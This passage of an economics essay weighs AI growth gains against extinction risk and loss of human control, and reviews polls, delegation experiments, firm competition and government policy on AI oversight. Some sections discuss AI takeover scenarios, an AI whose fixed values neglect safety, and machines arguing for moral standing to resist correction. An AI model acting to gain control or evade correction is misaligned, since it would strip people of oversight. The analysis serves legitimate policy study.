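The scale determines how much a year of life is worth. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses about $250,000, or about six times what an average American consumes in a year, based on the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life. On Growiec and Prettner's scale, a year of life is worth about 430 times annual consumption, or some $20 million, at θ = 1.5, and over $2 billion at θ = 2. If their formula instead values a year at six times consumption, the acceptable risks are much higher when θ is above 1.

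| Risk aversion | Acceptable risk, C₀ = 47,000 | Acceptable risk, C₀ = 100 | Acceptable risk, year of life worth six years' consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 | 45% | 64% | 59% |
| θ = 1.5 | 0.28% | 6.2% | 16% |
| θ = 2 | 0.001% | 0.5% | 8% |

The last column is the most believable because it matches how governments value lives when they decide what to spend on safety. In that column, more cautious planners still accept less risk, but the results don't support the claim that AI must be almost perfectly safe to be worth building.

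### How much growth the gamble buys

Raising growth from 1.75 to 30 percent forever could justify an 8 percent risk of extinction, but most economists expect far less growth from AI. The comparison also attributes all the extra growth to the takeover, although Growiec and Prettner expect powerful AI to raise growth somewhat even under human control.

Smaller growth gaps justify much less risk. The table shows the results of Growiec and Prettner's formula for two of them. The first is the gap between Sytsma's Tool World and Agent World. The second is the loss of at most 0.3 points of growth in the earlier bottleneck example when people kept 1 percent of the work. A year of life is again worth six years' consumption.

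| Risk aversion | From 1.75% to 30% growth | From 2.0% to 5.8% growth | From 5.5% to 5.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 | 59% | 16% | 1.3% |
| θ = 1.5 | 16% | 7% | 0.4% |
| θ = 2 | 8% | 4% | 0.2% |

If keeping human control of the most important decisions lowers annual growth by 0.3 percentage points, even a planner with low risk aversion would give up that control only if doing so added no more than about 1 percentage point to the risk of extinction. The figures assume each growth gap lasts forever. If growth slowed after a few decades, the acceptable risks would be lower.

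### Dangers that come later

AI could also start with good goals and become dangerous later, once people can no longer correct it. Growiec and Prettner calculate how far off certain extinction would have to be for the planner to accept the gamble. With θ = 1.5, a discount rate of 3 percent and growth of 30 percent, this is 196 years. At that discount rate, everything after year 196 makes up about 0.28 percent of the value of the future, so losing it for certain is as bad as a 0.28 percent chance of immediate extinction.

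With θ = 1, the planner would accept certain extinction after 42 years, within the lifetime of most children alive at the start. Many people would reject that bargain, which looks acceptable in large part because of the 3 percent discount rate. At a rate of 0.2 percent, the 42 years would rise to 267, and the more cautious planner's 196 years would rise to 3,567.

Growiec and Prettner also model a danger that builds up as the economy grows, for example through pollution or weapons. If the annual risk of extinction rises towards a fixed limit, a planner with θ = 1.5 would accept a limit of up to about 0.009 percent, and a planner with θ = 1 would accept up to 1.7 percent. They write that the planner with θ = 1.5 would never accept an annual risk that keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, but their table shows only that the acceptable level was too small for their numerical method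 to detect. A rough calculation suggests that this planner could accept a starting risk of around 1 in 20,000 a year. All these results use the scale on which a year of life is worth hundreds of years of consumption, so they are probably too strict.

### Longer lives

In Jones's simplest model, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, and each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. People should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, which is the ratio of the growth rate to the yearly risk. A year of life starts out worth six years of consumption and becomes worth more as people get richer.

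With θ = 1, people should stop after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total chance of extinction is one in three. With θ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the total risk is 4 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1, they should never start, even with θ = 1, because a year of life is already worth more than five years of consumption. A small disagreement about the risk can therefore change the recommendation from 40 years of use to none.

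In a second model, Jones considers a single risk at the start, followed by growth of 10 percent instead of 2. With θ = 2, the largest acceptable risk is 4.9 percent. Making everyone infinitely rich at once raises it only to 7.1 percent, because of the ceiling on welfare. But if the AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk rises to 29 percent. The ceiling doesn't limit the gains from longer lives, because a second century of life can be worth as much as the first.

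This is the strongest economic argument for accepting a substantial risk, and it would appeal most to people who are already ill. But AI under human control might find many of the same cures. If it found them ten years later, the gain from giving up control would be ten years of better medicine, and that would justify a risk much lower than 29 percent.

The result also becomes extreme when the planner cares more about the distant future. With a much lower discount rate, infinite wealth and a halved death rate, the acceptable risk at θ = 2 is 91 percent. Few people would accept such a high chance of human extinction so that, if humanity survived, later generations could live longer. Adding up discounted welfare seems a poor guide to choices this extreme.

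### Paying to reduce the danger

A society can also spend money to make AI safer. Growiec and Prettner estimate that a planner with θ = 1 would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. This is less strange than it sounds because they assume 30 percent annual growth, which would make up for the cut in about seven years. The same sacrifice would be unbearable in an economy growing at 2 percent.

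*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from a value of $10 million per life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person in the United States. The calculation counts only people alive today. Sytsma required the safety of Tool World to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times GDP, which by the same measure is the value of avoiding a 1.0 to 2.4 percent chance of death.

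Jones then calculates how much a country should spend if the risk over the next ten years is 1 percent and spending can remove up to half of it. In his March 2025 draft, the recommended amount is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the average is 8.1 percent. In a third of them, the best amount is zero, because the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it.

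These recommendations look too high given the value Jones himself places on a life. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. It would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, a reduction worth only about $33,000 per person. The model appears to mix yearly and ten-year units. The simpler calculation is still valid, and it justifies large spending if that spending removes most of a 1 percent risk, but nobody has shown that any known program would do so.

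### Waiting to learn

So far the planner has mostly made one choice for the whole economy. A society could instead allow AI in a few sectors first and expand its use as the dangers become clearer. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may lead to a disaster. If the disaster happens, the technology's damage exceeds its benefits in every sector that uses it, and some of those sectors can't switch back to the old one.

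In their example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20 percent, and if one is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance, to about 8 percent after 20 years and about 3 percent after 40.

The planner in this model is risk-neutral, caring only about the average result, but still adopts the technology slowly because half the sectors could not go back to the old one. If the old technology grows at 2 percent a year and the new one at 2.6 percent, the best level of adoption under the model's formula is only about 3 percent of sectors after 20 years and 78 percent after 40. If the new technology grows at 3.8 percent, the best level after 40 years is only 30 percent, and full adoption takes almost 60 years.

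In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a faster-growing technology calls for more caution because the damage grows with the technology. The model discounts the future at 4 percent a year, so permanent damage that grows at 2.6 percent a year adds up to about 71 times the first year's damage, while damage that grows at 3.8 percent adds up to 500 times. The case for more caution holds only when the damage exceeds what the technology produces. If the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. The model also requires growth below the discount rate, so it can't be applied to an economy growing at 30 percent.

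It also assumes that people learn about the danger equally fast no matter how few sectors use the technology. This is sometimes true, for example when they can learn from laboratory tests or experience abroad. But if problems show up only in use, a country that waits learns little, and people learn more from small trials like Utah's prescribing pilot than from a ban. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that this could justify some early experiments.

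Companies in the model adopt the technology too early because other people bear part of the damage. A tax on each sector's use of it, equal to the expected harm to others, would correct this. If governments don't know enough to set such taxes, they can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a longer track record.

### Whether faster growth could be safer

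Most of these comparisons treat life without the new technology as safe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) instead considers a world that already has dangerous technologies, where stopping progress is also risky. Suppose such a world has a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe each year until it develops good defenses. If that takes 100 years, the total risk is about 18 percent. If faster progress shortens it to 50 years and the annual risk stays the same, the total falls to about 10 percent. If the annual risk doubles over those 50 years, the total is still about 18 percent.

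Growth can also make people more willing to pay for safety, because richer people lose less by giving up a dollar of consumption and have better lives to protect. Risk could therefore rise at first and then fall as a society gets richer, a pattern called an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar proposed pattern for pollution. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. In an earlier version of their paper (2024), they say that faster growth typically raises total risk only if policy fails badly enough or the acceleration itself adds enough danger.

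The philosopher David Thorstad objects that the Kuznets-curve model ties risk to consumption, according to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, a forum post about his work. The most worrying risks plausibly come from technology instead, and without the link to consumption, the model gives no strong reason to expect those risks to fall.

The argument also supports faster growth under human control better than it supports an AI takeover, because people who grow richer can spend more on safety only if they still control the spending. Growiec and Prettner consider an AI that fixes its values before anyone discovers that growth is creating a danger. It might spend nothing on reducing that danger, which would eventually make extinction certain.

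How speed affects risk also depends on where the danger comes from. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of having a powerful AI model in use, which builds up month by month, from the danger of creating a stronger one, which comes with each advance. Slowing down alone adds months of the first danger without reducing the second. Extra time reduces the total risk only if people use it to make the models safer.

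Gan works through a scenario in which an AI company goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at almost everything in 18 months. At full speed, the chance of permanently losing control of AI is 75 percent. If the company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then resumes development up to a year late, the chance falls to 8 percent, but customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

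The company gives up so little by waiting because its computing power quadruples each year. After a one-year delay, development work that would have taken half of its computing power takes only an eighth, which leaves more for safety research and customers. The risk figures rest on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. If the research achieves much less than Gan assumes, a year won't be enough.

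### What the calculations leave out

Gan's catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control, whereas Jones, and Growiec and Prettner in their calculations, estimate the harm from extinction. In Growiec and Prettner's best outcome, an AI makes every important decision and makes people extremely rich. They give human control no value of its own, although many people would want to keep some control even then.

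Their formula shows how much this omission matters. In the model, a certain loss of 8 percent of all future welfare is as bad as an 8 percent chance of losing all of it. So with θ = 2 and a year of life worth six years' consumption, a planner would accept no risk of extinction if they thought losing control would make the rich future at least 8 percent worse. With θ = 1, that threshold rises to 59 percent.

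The models also let one planner decide for everyone. Jones points out that poorer people have more to gain from a gamble on growth. In his simplest model with θ = 2, someone with average US consumption would accept an annual extinction risk of up to 1.7 percent in return for 10 percent growth. Someone with half the average would accept up to 4 percent, and someone with twice the average only 0.8 percent. But everyone faces the same risk of extinction, while the gains may go mainly to people who own AI companies, so a poor person whose income didn't rise would bear the risk without benefiting.

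It is also a problem that estimates of θ come mostly from how individuals save, work and invest. Jones's planner treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of people, because each person's chance of dying is the same either way. Many people would consider extinction much worse, since nobody would be left to rebuild or have children. Allowing for this would lower the acceptable risk.

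The people who decide may be willing to accept more risk than the public. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make the choice, and think their public statements and careers suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk. They offer no measurements, but the difference could be important. On the scale that matches government practice, a public with θ = 2 would accept an 8 percent risk for 30 percent growth, while a leader with θ = 1 would accept a 59 percent risk on everyone's behalf.

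According to Growiec and Prettner, several heads of AI companies have said in interviews that the chance of an AI catastrophe is roughly 10 to 25 percent, and they have continued to develop the technology. Their decision to continue may reflect a willingness to take risks, but it would also make sense for a cautious person who expected a less careful rival to build the same system anyway.

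## Whether societies can choose, and what they choose

Most Americans want a more cautious approach to AI than the one its developers are taking. In poll after poll, they say people should stay in control of AI, even if that slows it down. It is less clear how large a slowdown they would accept. Even a society that agrees on what it wants may not get it if its firms compete with each other and its government competes with other countries.

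### What people say

The most lopsided result comes from the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), which asked 1,004 likely US voters in February 2026 to choose between two statements. In the first, AI serves people without replacing them, humans stay in charge, society prevents concentrations of power, children and privacy get strong protection, and companies answer for the harm they cause. In the second, AI advances fast without heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works. Eighty percent of voters chose the first statement and 10 percent chose the second.

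The institute campaigns for limits on AI. It used the survey to test principles from the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which it has endorsed along with Acemoglu, several unions and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The question also combines human control with other popular causes, so a voter who cared only about protecting children had good reason to choose Statement A. Statement B, as the institute summarizes it, offers speed but doesn't mention cures or higher incomes.

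A narrower question produced a similar result. By 77 percent to 11, voters preferred keeping AI under human control to giving it more independence for the sake of speed and scale. Under the human control option, people would decide what to delegate and could stop systems when needed. That describes overall control, so someone who wanted agents to run most offices without approval could agree with it, as long as people had chosen that arrangement and could end it.

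Other pollsters have found similar majorities with more balanced questions. In a 2025 Gallup survey that Vigers and Lall describe in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 80 percent of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent wanted the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer rules.

By October 2026, 64 percent of US adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent thought it was too slow, according to an AP-NORC survey covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Most also considered it highly important to grow the economy. Respondents rated each goal separately and did not have to choose between them.

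Some of the public's aims are hard to reconcile. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI down without stopping it, but most also think the United States must develop it faster than China does. When pollsters make people choose, they still tend to choose regulation. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters chose mandatory safety standards over every alternative offered.

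The preference for caution extends beyond the United States, though its strength varies by country. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary regulations that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each feature mattered.

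People chose regulations that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. That was about four times the effect of either of the other features. In many of the pairs, both regulations had the same aim, so the figure understates the preference. If the pairs were random, people probably chose safety about 60 percent of the time when the choice was between safety and innovation, which is a clear majority but far from 8 to 1.

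The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and too small to distinguish from chance in China. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in countries at an earlier stage of development care more about growth, which fits Jones's point that poorer people have more to gain from it. Within countries, however, people with high incomes, a good education and professional jobs had a weaker preference for safety than others, the opposite of what Jones's model predicts. Perhaps these people expect a larger share of the gains from AI.

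### Putting a price on control

None of these surveys specifies how much growth people would have to give up. Naming a price can change answers a lot. In a Politico poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37 percent of people would support a new data center in their area, but only 23 percent would if it added $5 a month to their energy bill, and 12 percent if it added $50. The poll question wasn't about human control, but support for control might also fall if people knew how much growth they would give up.

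A pollster could ask people whether they would accept an income about 5.5 percent lower in 20 years than it would otherwise be. That is the result of growing at 5.5 percent a year instead of 5.8, the larger of the two losses in the earlier example in which people kept 1 percent of the work. The pollster could also ask about an income 39 percent lower, which is how far Sytsma's Tool World falls behind Agent World over 20 years at the median gap in growth. Many people might accept the first loss and refuse the second.

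National averages can also hide the views of the people a decision affects most. AI can speed up decisions about welfare benefits, but it has also led to unfair denials and false accusations of fraud. Mengchen Dong and colleagues asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain how much accuracy they would trade for speed. The public generally tolerated modest losses of accuracy. Benefit claimants were less willing to accept AI than non-claimants, who overestimated how willing claimants were. A government that followed the average could therefore impose a trade-off that claimants reject.

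Experiments can measure how much money people will give up for control, at least in small decisions. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let participants bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Given their own beliefs about who would answer correctly, participants would have maximized their expected earnings by betting on themselves 56.4 percent of the time, but they did so 64.9 percent of the time. On average, participants were willing to give up 8 to 15 percent of their expected earnings to keep control.

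Those participants were reluctant to depend on another person, but people are also reluctant to delegate to machines. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) found that participants delegated too little to both an AI agent and a human one, even after learning that the agents performed better. They were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human, which suggests that their reluctance came more from wanting to make their own decisions than from distrust of AI.

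### The help people prefer and the help that works

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people choose the kind of AI help that serves them best. In the study, 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three. Each player held colored chips that were worth different amounts to each player, and nobody knew the others' values. On each turn, one player offered a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two could accept or decline. A group gained when chips moved to players who valued them more.

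Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model. An Advisor suggested a move, which the player could change or ignore. A Coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A Delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it. In every game, players could decline the help and make their own moves.

In an earlier experiment, groups without AI achieved 53.7 percent of the largest possible gain. The table shows how much each kind of help raised that figure and which kind players said they would want if they played again.

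| Kind of help | Players who preferred it | Change in the group's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 points |
| None | 21% | |

The most popular kind of help did almost nothing for the players, while the Delegate, which took control away from them, seems to have helped the most. The evidence for that gain is only suggestive, although Zhu and colleagues call it significant in their abstract. If the Delegate had no effect, a difference that large would appear by chance about 3 percent of the time. But the study compared three kinds of help, which made a chance finding more likely, and correcting for this raises the figure to 10 percent.

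Players also didn't have to pay for their preference, and nobody had told them that the AI bargained better than people. They may just have wanted to watch an unfamiliar system before trusting it.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter", in which people weaken or ignore good suggestions. Players who asked the Advisor for an offer changed it 29 percent of the time, more often to shrink the trade than to enlarge it. But this filter seems to explain little of the difference, because in their data, accepted trades that began with AI help were worth nearly the same to the two traders combined, 3.20 in Advisor games and 3.29 in Delegate games. Trades that players proposed without help differed more, at 2.68 and 3.11 respectively.

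Seeing the Delegates' bolder offers may have made everyone trade better. Or good bargainers may have been more likely to make their own offers when the only help available was a Delegate. The time limit could also have mattered, because the AI took about 11 seconds of each 60-second turn, leaving players less time to consider its advice.

The Delegates did not behave like the hard bargainers that Acemoglu fears. In Delegate games, players who made all their own offers still did better on average than players in games without AI, though that difference could also be due to chance. However, a short game with strangers favors delegation because it has a clear score and nobody needs to protect a reputation or a working relationship. Zhu and colleagues point out that the even swaps people favor can build trust over time, which this experiment doesn't measure.

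People's preference for control may also weaken with practice, since experienced users of Claude Code turn off approvals more often than new ones do.

### Two firms and a liability charge

A firm that wants to keep human review may be unable to afford it once a rival stops. Suppose two firms each choose whether to have people review what their software does or to let it act without review. The table shows what a firm earns.

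| | Rival keeps review | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps review | 10 | 5 |
| Firm delegates | 12 | 8 |

If the rival keeps review, the firm earns 12 by delegating and 10 by keeping review. If the rival delegates, the firm earns 8 by delegating and 5 by keeping review. Each firm earns more by delegating whatever the other does, so both delegate and earn 8 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had kept review. If only one firm went back to review, its earnings would fall to 5. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

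Now suppose the law makes a firm pay 5 for harm caused by delegating without review. A firm that delegates alone earns 7, less than the 10 it would earn by keeping review. If both delegate, each earns 3, and either could raise that to 5 by going back to review. Both firms therefore keep review and each earn 10, and neither pays the charge.

Any charge above 3 would have this effect. With a charge between 2 and 3, each firm would keep review only if it expected the other to do the same, so two firms that had already stopped reviewing might never start again. Weak enforcement can cause the same problem. If regulators catch only half of the firms that break the rule, a charge of 5 costs each of those firms 2.5 on average, which isn't enough to make either firm resume review on its own.

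A firm caught in this race has good reason to ask for a rule that binds both it and its rivals. That may be partly why leaders of companies building the most advanced AI are calling for a slowdown to let regulation catch up, as the Los Angeles Times reports, while their companies keep developing it.

However, the example leaves out customers. Two shops that compete by cutting prices also earn less than if both kept prices high, and that is usually good for everyone else. If delegation makes a service cheaper and harms nobody, a charge would protect the firms' profits at their customers' expense. The case for liability depends on harm that the firm doesn't pay for, such as the damage from an unchecked safety report.

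It is hard to tell how much competition affects real firms' decisions. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies for acknowledgment of 24 risks from AI. In a companion study, 272 experts had ranked racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety among the most severe, but almost no company acknowledged it. Companies may feel this pressure but prefer not to discuss it. The sample also leaves out developers that were not yet publicly traded.

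### When the rivals are countries

Countries can face the same choice as the two firms, but no court above them can impose the charge. Trump opposes slowing AI development because he is concerned that China will gain an advantage. In the table, this corresponds to the United States getting 5 while China gets 12.

Countries can still punish each other by ending cooperation. Suppose two countries make the choice in the table every year, and each keeps review until it finds that the other has delegated, and then delegates permanently. A country that breaks the agreement gains 2 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. Keeping the agreement is therefore worthwhile if the country values each year at least half as much as the year before.

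This becomes harder if cheating takes longer to discover. If discovery took three years, the cheating country would gain 2 each year until then, and keeping the agreement would be worthwhile only if the country valued each year at least 79 percent as much as the year before. Inspections that find violations quickly could make an agreement possible between governments that don't trust each other.

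Even good inspections might fail if a short lead could become permanent. A government that expected one year of unrestricted AI to give it lasting dominance would not worry much about its rival's response in the second year.

### How much control costs to coordinate

How hard it is to reach an agreement also depends on what people would have to give up. In 2014 Christiano argued that preventing rapid growth would take unprecedented coordination and impose large losses on people alive at the time. He compared it to environmental problems, which seem to cause clearer harm and to require less coordination and smaller sacrifices to prevent. He thought that preventing machines with alien aims from gaining influence would require much smaller sacrifices than preventing rapid growth.

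The growth estimates give this distinction some support. If two countries start at equal size, and one hands over every decision and grows at 5.8 percent a year while the other keeps the most important decisions and grows at 5.5 percent, the first will produce 57 percent of their combined output after a century. If the second country instead allows AI only as a tool and grows at 2.0 percent, the first will produce more than 97 percent.

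A country could therefore keep a form of control that only slightly slows its growth, even for generations, without being overwhelmed by a less careful rival, but it might lose most of its influence if the control slowed growth a lot. Both conclusions assume that the growth gaps last and that influence depends only on output, but a small lead in weapons could matter much more than a small lead in GDP.

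Growth and machine influence may also be harder to separate than Christiano's distinction suggests. If the fastest growth requires machines to make the most important decisions, as Growiec and Prettner argue, restricting their influence limits growth.

Christiano expected that most people would not care much whether the people or machines holding resources shared their long-term values. He also thought that machines might argue persuasively for equal moral standing, which would make societies reluctant to act against them. Recent polls suggest that he underestimated public concern, though respondents can say that humans should stay in control without having to give anything up.

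### Whether the outcome is inevitable

The essay *All Watched Over* (2026), by a writer who works on AI safety, disputes the claim that market forces will make people hand over control. The writer accepts that more computing power will make AI more intelligent, but argues that this doesn't determine how a society is organized. People, institutions and legislators can choose how to trade off efficiency, safety and individual autonomy. Handing everything to AI might make sense for a society that wanted to produce as much energy as fast as possible, but nobody has to adopt that goal.

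In the discussion below the essay, the writer added that people can choose how much autonomy to give agents. A reader objected that people who pursue goals such as money and power can use what they gain to get more, while people who pursue good relationships can't, so influence gradually shifts towards the first group. Societies could coordinate to prevent this, but the reader thought that would be harder in the decentralized world the essay favors. The essay recommends checks and balances like those in the US government, but it doesn't explain how they would restrain a rival country.

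Within a country, institutions can change what competing firms do. Saeri and colleagues cite research on a British rule that required publicly listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions. Those companies then cut their emissions by about 8 percent relative to European peers. California's freeway ban on Waymo is a more forceful example. Both worked because a government had authority over the firms, and that authority ultimately depends on citizens who can influence the government. If gradual disempowerment weakened that influence, societies might lose a choice they have now.

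### What governments have chosen

The EU's AI Act contains one of the clearest legal protections for local control. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override their output and stop them. For most systems, the article doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so a human on the loop can be enough. The organization that uses the system chooses who can override it, and the article gives a rejected job applicant no veto.

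These duties do not apply yet. For most high-risk uses, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the starting date from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, they moved it from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028.

Another part of the Act, already in force, protects overall control. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). In effect, the Commission can impose the kind of charge that changes the two firms' decisions, but only on companies seeking business in Europe.

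On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham's warning that AI might soon improve itself without human direction concerns overall control. The compact would protect local control only if countries agreed that human oversight includes the power to block particular decisions.

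In the United States, Trump has resisted both binding rules and a slowdown, and 67 percent of adults disapprove of his handling of AI. In a June 2026 executive order, he called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and said that this created no licensing requirement. But that month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

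The US government has therefore kept considerable overall control while rejecting general limits. It uses orders to decide which models companies can release, but these orders give workers, patients and local officials no say in what those models do. Case-by-case orders also change firms' incentives less than a standing rule would, because a firm can't tell in advance what will bring a penalty.

Governments have not yet decided which kind of human control over autonomous weapons to protect. After 13 years of discussion, they agreed at a UN conference in Geneva on November 21, 2026, to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances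 autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

If the text required a person to approve each target, it would protect local control. If it only required commanders to limit where and for how long a weapon could operate, and to be able to call it off, it would protect overall control. An approval requirement would also need to specify how much time and information the person approving each target must have.
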